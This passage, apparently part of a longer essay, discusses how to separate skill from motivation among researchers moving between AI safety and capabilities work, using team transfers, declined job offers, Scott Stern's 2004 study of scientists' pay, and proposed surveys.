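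A second source of evidence is people who change teams within one company at the same pay. They keep their shares, their location and often their access to computing power, so the remaining factors are mostly skill and motivation. If the company assigns people to the new team instead of asking for volunteers, motivation should have much less effect on who moves. Anthropic's reassignments in the spring of 2026 came close to such assignment, but most of the people it moved went to security and reliability work, and only for a few months.

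A better version would move people in both directions, for example between pretraining and interpretability, and record how long each person took to complete useful work without help. This would directly test whether the two moves are equally hard, as the distance formula assumes. With 20 people moving each way, the company would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researchers would also have to agree on what counts as useful work, since interpretability teams often have no result as clear as a pretraining team's better model.

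Declined offers are the best evidence of motivation. Suppose two fields each have 100 safety researchers who look similar, and five in each leave for capabilities work. Six researchers received offers in the first field and 60 in the second. Employers therefore wanted few people in the first field, whereas in the second they wanted most people and 55 declined. Nobody publishes the real figures.

Scott Stern's *Do scientists pay to be scientists?* (2004) used job offers in this way, comparing the different offers that each biologist received. Because each comparison involved the same person, differences in ability could not explain differences in pay. Firms that let their scientists take part in open science tended to offer lower wages, which suggests that scientists give up income for work they value. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers lists Stern's paper beside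 his own under "preferences and adjustment costs".

A survey of safety researchers could cover which capabilities jobs they were offered in the past two years, at what pay, and why they refused. A matching survey of capabilities researchers could cover safety jobs. Both would still miss people who never applied because they assumed they would fail or would never consider the work. Including approaches from recruiters would catch some of these people, since a company that contacts a researcher unprompted has already decided that they probably have the skill.
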